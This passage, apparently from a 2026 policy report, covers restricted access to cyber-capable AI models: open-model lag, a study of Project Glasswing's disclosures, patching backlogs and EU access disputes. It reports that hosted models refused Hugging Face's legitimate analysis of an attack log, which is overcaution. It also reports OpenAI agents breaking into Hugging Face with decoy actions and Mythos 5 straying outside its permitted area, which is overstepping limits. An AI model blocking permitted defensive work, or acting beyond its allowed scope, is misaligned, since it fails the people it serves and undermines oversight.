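In Commey's model, early access gives selected defenders an exclusive lead only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Work they finish later still has value.

Suppose that defenders complete deployment at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, and the public release comes after τ years. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means deployment takes just under five months on average. With a one-year window, the chance of success is about 70%. An unlimited window would raise it only to 72%, because an attacker who is going to finish before the defender has usually done so within the first year.

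If deployment is slow and attackers are quick, even a long head start helps very little. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year head start then works 11% of the time, and no head start, however long, does much better.

Deployment here includes fixing flaws as well as finding them. By June, Anthropic thought the bottleneck in cybersecurity had become checking, disclosing and patching the many flaws that models like Mythos can find. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* has no data on whether users installed the fixes.

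A fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. For these flaws, the defenders' head start ended when the fix became public, regardless of which other models were available.

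### How long a lead lasts

AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders who can use the best closed models can act before anyone can download a similar model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

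The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models even when it was released. The upper end of the range therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

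The open models were also much cheaper to use. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Other measurements of cyber ability gave similar lags. In April, the safety research firm Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of tasks that the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compared models on an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported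 the result in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Open models were closer in general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated the gap at about 4.4 months in September. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These estimates use different tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone looking only at general scores would probably expect dangerous cyber abilities to spread sooner than they have.

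Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of the value of leads this long. A rival's open release ends the window just as the developer's own would. The table uses the same baseline attackers throughout and varies how long defenders take to deploy.

| Average time to deploy protection | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 1 year | 25% | 35% | 44% |
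| 2 years | 13% | 20% | 26% |

Each figure is the chance that a typical defender finishes in time. The figures are somewhat too low if the open release is the attackers' main route, because the calculation then counts that release twice. Even so, a defender who cuts the time it takes to install fixes from two years to five months gains far more than one whose lead grows from four months to twelve. This suggests that a developer running a restricted programme should put at least as much effort into helping its partners install fixes as into keeping the model closed for longer.

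### What rivals had reached by December 2026

In June, Anthropic forecast that others would catch up within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's estimate was shorter, but it was based on how long open models had taken to match older closed ones. AISI cautioned that this result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

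Rivals with closed models followed quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though GPT-5.5 scored lower on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits (40.7 against 57.2). In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed it at least once, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart. The testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. On this test, Anthropic's lead in raw capability therefore lasted four months at most, and after that the public's access depended on safeguards.

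The joint assessment was mainly about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July and published as open weights 11 days later. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, and Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April, so K3 was about five months behind on this test. It was much weaker at building exploits. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models did so on 20.

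In August, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. It first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so American companies were not the only ones restricting access. By late October the model was openly available. The security firm Irregular then tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

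Whether open models had caught up by the end of the year depends heavily on the task. In a November test by the security company A Security, models searched web applications for planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test did not include a Claude model or OpenAI's specialist cyber models.

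The gap was larger in longer attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model reached 73% of the goals in two simulated company networks built by the evaluation company Vals, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with restricted Daybreak access, reached 81%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker who can make ten attempts for the price of one may accept the lower success rate.

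The gap was widest when a model had to adapt to an unfamiliar system. In *php2shell*, the security firm Hacktron reports giving five models a working exploit for a published flaw and asking them to make it work against a different, realistic setup. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. None of the three open models succeeded, although GLM-5.3 had more than 20 hours. This was one task from one firm, but it fits the pattern in the other results.

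Many attackers would also struggle to run the strongest open models themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running K3. In Mozilla's comparison of general ability, the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model, according to Tom's Hardware. Attackers without such machines could rent a hosted copy, but the host might notice what they were doing. These obstacles give a little protection against opportunistic attackers and hardly any against a state.

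Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that both models broke through AISI's toughest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, but GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt on the same network.

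For a small hospital, whether an open model can already break into systems like its own may matter more than how far open models are behind the best closed ones. K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and the joint assessment concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help if someone gave it a way in. For organisations with networks like that, the time to prepare had arguably run out by August, well before Anthropic's forecast window opened. Organisations with stronger defences still had some time left in December, because open models had not yet matched closed ones on long or unfamiliar attacks.

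## Did restricted access help defenders?

Early access to Mythos Preview probably helped some of the world's largest software makers find and fix more flaws in their own code. The best evidence is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study of Project Glasswing by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk could see when a firm published a fix but not when anyone installed it, so we don't know how much safer people's computers became.

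### Thirteen firms with access

Mosk used public records, mainly the CVE list, an international catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number and a date and names the maker of the affected product. The data cover 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Other catalogues show which of these flaws attackers are known to have exploited.

The group with access consists of Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's ownership rule had barred them from all its models since September 2025, but they could use Chinese models. The study therefore compares Mythos Preview with weaker AI tools, not with no AI. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but they publish so few flaws in the CVE list that including them made no difference.

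As a check, Mosk also used a comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China, such as Adobe, Intel and Oracle. That comparison stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June.

The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among firms without access from the change among firms with it. The result is the effect of access only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

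### More flaws disclosed, and no slower fixes

Between October 2025 and September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, disclosures by the firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk measured growth in logarithms, so a doubling counts equally for a firm with ten flaws a month and one with a hundred. The estimate was 0.784, a rise of about 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). An average firm with access had been disclosing 29 flaws a month and disclosed about 36 more a month.

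| Measure | Firms with access, before launch | Change relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws | 29 a month per firm | Up about 120% |
| High-impact flaws | 14 a month per firm | Up about 150% |
| Flaws an outsider can exploit remotely without an account | 5 a month per firm | Up about 110% |
| Share exploited within a month of publication | 1.4% | Down 0.9 percentage points |
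| Share already exploited when published | 1.2% | Down 0.8 percentage points |

The number of high-impact flaws the firms found (those that could do more damage than the typical flaw) rose the most, so the firms did not pad the total with trivial bugs. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors that make a program crash, the kind AI finds most easily.

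The dates suggest that the firms were not just clearing out old reports. A firm reserves a catalogue number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the entry later. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise. A firm that finds a flaw itself may reserve the number only once the fix is ready, so this interval is a poor measure of how long fixes took.

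To measure how quickly software makers fix flaws, Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to makers and records when each one ships a fix. Makers with access to Mythos fixed these flaws as quickly as before, relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also found that the security teams for four versions of Linux, none of which had access, still typically passed on fixes within a day of publication. Both measures leave out flaws that a maker has found but not yet fixed or disclosed, which is where a backlog would build up.

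### Why attackers exploited a smaller share

Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, and the likelihood that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day attackers were already using fell by about 70%. Relative to large non-Chinese firms, that likelihood fell by about 60%.

The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably after the launch, so these figures don't show a fall in attacks. Before the launch, the thirteen firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. Disclosures then roughly doubled, which would halve the share even if attackers still exploited 6.5. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

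Disclosures doubled, which could have led to many more attacks, but there is no sign that it did. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, working exploit code also became public for about two thirds more of the firms' flaws than before. This is a risk for anyone who installs fixes slowly.

If Mythos is letting firms fix flaws before attackers find them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk would not expect to see this yet, because attackers had developed most of the April-to-September zero-days before the launch. One bad case in the autumn involved Broadcom, a Glasswing launch partner. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in its VMware vCenter product for more than two months before Broadcom released a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

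Industry-wide figures fit the dilution explanation. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to all published flaws fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. But attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools, or 1.3%, close to the overall rate. That rate should be lower if AI mostly found flaws that attackers don't care about, though 14 cases are too few to settle the matter.

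More hopefully, VulnCheck (2026) found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Because this share counts only exploited flaws, it does not depend on how many harmless ones firms disclose. But the 2026 figure covers all makers and includes three months before Glasswing's launch, so Glasswing can't explain much of the drop.

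### What happened to outside researchers

Large software makers have long paid bug bounties to outside researchers who find flaws. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and were now competing with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the pattern among other researchers. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were just as likely to be active in a given month. So they seem to have moved to other firms' code rather than quit, and some of the benefit of Mythos may have reached firms that never had access to it.

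The drop was small in absolute terms because most bounty hunters report very few flaws. The 981 who had done more than half their 2024 work on the affected code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports on that code may also have been declining since 2025, before Mythos existed. Mosk counts credited flaws, not hours or income, so a researcher who worked twice as hard for the same number of credits would appear unharmed.

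Bounty hunters may have faced new competition from each other as well as from company teams. Outsiders' reports to the firms with access tripled, and most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024. Many of these newcomers were presumably using public AI models. The trend had started before Glasswing. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the networking program HAProxy, who was getting 5 to 10 security reports a day by early April, up from two or three a week a couple of years before. Most were correct, and every day some bug was reported by more than one person, which he had never seen before. A bounty hunter whose bug someone else reports first loses out even if the company's own team finds nothing.

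### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. This increase is the most direct evidence that Mythos helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports from individual researchers with no listed employer, who are unlikely to have had Mythos, rose from 11 a month per firm to 33, so something besides restricted access was clearly increasing the number of flaws found. For some other disclosures, the records don't name a finder.

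The 120% figure also covers a period when access was no longer very restricted. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with Mythos had disclosures about 27% higher than in February in their first month of access and about 68% higher in their second. The largest increases came from June onwards. By then Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public and OpenAI was giving vetted defenders its own cyber models, while Chinese firms still had no access to Anthropic's models. From that point, the comparison reflects access to American models in general more than membership in Glasswing.

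Mosk tried to separate the effect of Mythos from that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. Adding a separate term for everything that changed at these firms from February on lowers the estimated effect of Mythos access from about 120% to about 63%. The lower figure may be a little too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation attributes any effect in that month to Opus 4.6.

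The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives an even smaller effect, about 40%. These firms could use the same public models, so they are arguably the better comparison for judging what restriction added. But the result covers only two months of access and is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from a 5% fall to a doubling.

The estimate is probably also too low, because some of the 26 firms seem to have had Mythos, perhaps as unnamed members of Glasswing. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and cited faster fixing at Oracle as part of the same trend. Mosk counts both companies as firms without access in April and May, when Oracle's disclosures more than doubled. Including Oracle in that group would make the Glasswing firms' increase look smaller by comparison.

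A more cautious estimate than the headline figure is therefore that Mythos access added roughly 40% to 65%, which is still a large increase for a few months.

### Were the Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Anthropic's chosen partners have large security teams that might have stepped up their searches in 2026 anyway. Mosk can't rule this out but ran several sensible checks. There was no effect when the launch was dated a year earlier. The increase was still about 100% after allowing the firms with access their own growth trend since January 2024. Dropping any single firm changed little, so the result does not depend on Google or Microsoft alone.

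The Chinese firms are much smaller. Before the launch, the 27 best known each disclosed about five flaws a month, compared with 29 for a firm with access. When Mosk limited the Chinese group to these 27, leaving out hundreds of minor vendors, the effect shrank to about 90%.

Chinese firms also face different disclosure rules. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. A constant difference in rules doesn't bias the comparison, but if China had tightened its rules in April, Chinese firms would have disclosed less and the method would have wrongly attributed the resulting gap to Mythos. Mosk found instead that disclosed flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and that more of them were credited to independent researchers. Public data don't include flaws that the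 authorities kept out of every database, but there is no particular reason to think this became more common in April.

The exploitation results are less reliable. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for firms with access. Mosk had only eight Chinese flaws known to have been exploited within three months, against 59 at the firms with access. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms is better here, and it showed a significant fall in exploitation over three months but not over one.

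### Ten thousand serious flaws

On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all thirteen firms and all severity levels.

Both numbers can be right. Software makers usually wait for a fix before publishing a bug, and many bugs never get a catalogue number, especially those in a company's private systems. Despite its 2,000 bugs, Cloudflare has no catalogue entries for April or May. Mosk's figures may therefore greatly understate what the partners found. If thousands of serious flaws are waiting for fixes, the figures also leave out the slowest part of the work.

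The 10,000 figure is hard to assess because Anthropic did not publish a full breakdown, understandably, since details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that this amounts to asking for trust. Anthropic's separate search of open-source code offers a rough check. Human reviewers examined 1,752 flaws there that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as that serious. If the partners' figures needed the same correction, about 6,200 would remain, still a very large number for six weeks.

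Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 large software makers and open-source projects disclosed about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and about 2,500 in July. Their monthly record before Mythos was about 490. This is solid evidence that disclosures surged, but not that Glasswing caused the surge. The 21 include both Glasswing members and firms from Mosk's comparison group, most of the surge came after Fable 5 went on sale, and Epoch AI notes that people may have been looking harder for flaws.

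Publication habits also affect disclosure counts. Oracle went from about 28 disclosures a month before the launch to more than 700 a month from June to September, overtaking both Microsoft and Google. In the spring it had announced a switch from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). The switch moves disclosures from one month to another, but it can't explain a 25-fold rise on its own.

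### The patching backlog

Backlogs are easiest to see in open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the fixes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its own staff and outside security firms have found there with Claude models. The tally excludes Glasswing partners' work on their own code.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
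| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In May, when 75 of 530 serious flaws had patches, Anthropic pointed out that most reports were only weeks old, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were already overloaded. Reports were still accumulating in the autumn, so their newness may partly explain the November figure too. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, which suggests that the overload was real.

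The true number of patches may be even lower than 629. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Another 1,654 entries were duplicates. The gap between the two patch counts remains unexplained, and Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it lowered several totals in November after finding many duplicates among its reports.

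Some of the reports were also of little value. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Garrity (2026)yielded an earlier analysis of the ledger, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

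This doesn't contradict Mosk's finding that fixes were no slower. Unlike volunteers with day jobs, Microsoft and Apple can assign paid engineers to a flood of reports. Restricting the model did not protect the volunteers, since one well-funded company with access was enough to overwhelm them.

Users then have to install the fixes. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update and more than 1,400 in October's, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Administrators have to test these updates first because an update can break things, as one from Microsoft did in April when it sent some servers into a restart loop. They can at least prioritise, since only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November were on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. But an administrator who falls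 behind has less time to catch up than before. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers found at least one criminal or state operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved.

Nobody has good data on how quickly users installed these fixes. We would know much more about whether Glasswing worked if a study linked Mosk's disclosures to scans of the software versions organisations run.

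### Would wider release have done better?

Mosk's study can't show whether restricting access helped defenders. It compares firms that had access to Mythos with firms that didn't, at a time when, as far as Mosk knows, attackers didn't have it. A general release in April would also have changed what attackers could do, and the data don't show by how much.

There is a little evidence on whether more defenders could have used a strong model. In May, Anthropic began offering its code scanner, Claude Security, to business customers. In three weeks, they used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributed the speed to companies fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteer maintainers.

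Organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it were the most likely to benefit from wider access. Many of them were outside Glasswing in April. Vetting more of these organisations and giving them the model would have been much less risky than giving it to everyone, and could well have produced more fixes. Volunteer projects would probably have received more duplicate reports if more people had searched their code with Mythos, unless money or engineers came with the reports.

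Anthropic could have learned more from its June expansion by admitting the 150 or so new organisations in random order over a few months. Researchers could then have compared early and late entrants without relying on Chinese firms. Some hospitals and water companies would have had to wait longer for access, which may be why no developer has tried this.

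## How do these decisions affect people who depend on access?

Security teams plan months ahead, so a team that builds a model into its work needs to know whether it will still have that model next quarter, and on what terms. In 2026 this was hard to predict because developers chose users by criteria that outsiders could not see, changed the terms between model versions, and ran safeguards that refused requests during an emergency. Two developers could also give the same applicant different answers.

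### Which banks had Mythos?

In early May, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as a user of Mythos Preview. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported that, according to Reuters' sources, Bank of America had also been in Project Glasswing from the start, and that other US banks had recently announced they had access. A bank in Frankfurt could not see the full list of users or the rule for choosing them.

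Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they could compete on equal terms. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that European finance officials warned that EU companies could fall behind American ones in preparing for AI-assisted attacks. Nagel's request would have been hard to meet, since Europe has thousands of banks and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted. But a published rule on access would have let each bank decide whether to apply or work on other defences.

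In July the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly complained that developers often don't explain their criteria or process for limiting access. The Commission accepted that developers may have good safety reasons for the limits, but warned that the lack of explanation could keep public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure from getting these tools in time.

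Anthropic answered part of this complaint in October, when it published its entry requirements. But its highest tier, which covers the networks that banks use to transfer money, still involves a joint review with the US government. A European team that tests those networks therefore depends partly on a foreign government's judgement.

### Refused requests during an attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security staff had to search a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had reached, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which of their actions were decoys. The staff first sent the material to models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish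 a defender investigating an attack from an attacker.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported the refusals on 20 July, before Hugging Face had said whose models were involved. Nine days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

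GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but for reading a log, that gap mattered much less than the fact that it didn't refuse.

Advance approval might have helped, and Anthropic's Defense Access tier has offered it since October. But the July attack lasted from the 9th to the 13th. If a team applied only after discovering a similar attack and waited two days for an answer, it could lose much of the time when a model would be most useful.

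Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, repeated the advice in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*. Hugging Face may not be the only company to have had this problem, since The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a similar experience on its writer's team.

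Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. That seems right, because a filter that let through every file of attack commands would also let through an attacker's files. The problem was that a known company had no quick way to show that it was under attack.

### Two answers for Brussels

On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but Regnier could not say whether they would lead to access. Quartz (2026) reports that George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said AI developers alone should not decide what is safe. Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic's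 restriction could expose Europe to attacks and make it more dependent on American suppliers.

OpenAI gave up less than the comparison suggests. GPT-5.5-Cyber was a less restricted version of a model already on public sale, while Mythos Preview was much more capable than anything the public could use. OpenAI was also trying to win European customers. Raconteur lists Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, and dozens of others as having access to GPT-5.5.

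The offer was still useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model it had tested. But GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so Raconteur probably went too far in concluding that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could with Mythos.

Anthropic was responsible for only part of the delay in EU access. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, it invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms. Anthropic had also reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access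 to Mythos*. Two weeks after the meeting, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models worldwide.

European politicians tried to speed up access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

The two sets of talks ended within days of each other. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and on 10 September, five months after the first Mythos announcement, the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure mattered. We also don't know whether the AI Act's enforcement powers, which the Commission gained on 2 August, influenced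 Anthropic. If they did, governments without such powers should expect a longer wait.

### ENISA's year

ENISA's experience from April to December shows how little one security organisation could settle in advance.

| Date (2026) | Event | ENISA's position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | No access |
| 11 May | The Commission confirms OpenAI's offer | The Commission has not decided which EU bodies will use GPT-5.5-Cyber |
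| 29 May | Anthropic offers ENISA access to Mythos | An offer, but no working access |
| 12 June | The US government orders limits on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | Talks continue, with a new legal obstacle |
| 7 July | The Commission publishes its action plan | ENISA is to help write guidance on access and build a testing platform by the end of the year |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Access within about a week |
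| 10 September | The Commission confirms access to Mythos 5 | Testing, for defensive use only |
| 5 November | EU bodies issue a joint warning after a wave of cyber incidents | ENISA monitors the incidents and supports the response |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | The September confirmation covered only Mythos 5 |
| 10 November | ENISA reports on the state of EU cybersecurity | Its director calls for faster sharing of information |
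| 31 December | Deadline for the access guidance and testing platform | Both are due |

By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed. The Commission's spokesman said that ENISA did not have it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told Techzine that AISI did not have it either, although AISI had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

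A model can change a lot between versions. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 strayed outside its permitted area far less often than Mythos 5 did. An ENISA report on Mythos 5's behavior could therefore have been badly out of date two months after the agency began testing. ENISA could repeat its tests on each version, but only if Anthropic supplied each one promptly.

The November incidents affected refrigeration systems in several EU countries. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that ENISA and other EU bodies urged organisations to reduce their exposure immediately. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that the incidents and the development of frontier AI models both revealed "operational gaps", according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*, but he did not say that AI had caused the incidents. ENISA had to help with the response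 regardless of how far its model tests had progressed, so security teams have good reason not to base their emergency plans on a model they are still negotiating to access.

### Why states cannot plan around access

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a government that buys access to a foreign model can't treat the risk of losing it like an ordinary supply problem. Most continuity plans assume that a supplier has broken down and is trying to restore its service. In June, Anthropic's models were working, but the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

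The US order took effect within days, far faster than a government can find a new supplier. It had no published criteria, and customers' contracts generally gave them no remedy. Buying the model through another company's cloud gave no protection, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. A government can also restore access selectively, and might ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

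Attackers have less reason to worry about losing access. They can keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded, or sign up for commercial accounts under false pretences. A country can therefore lose the best tools for defence with very little effect on its attackers.

Foreign leaders objected for similar reasons. According to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and the European Commission said that US controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models. Ferren argues in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that such doubts also hurt the United States, because its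 bases in countries like Japan rely on local power, water and communications.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate standing assurances, including published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such assurances would help against another order like the one in June, but much less against a developer's own decisions, because a promise from Washington not to block ENISA would not oblige Anthropic to supply Mythos 5.1.

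### What would national capability cost?

The obvious alternative is for a country to have its own models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of several ways to do this.

| Option | Rough cost | What the country gets |
|---|---|---|
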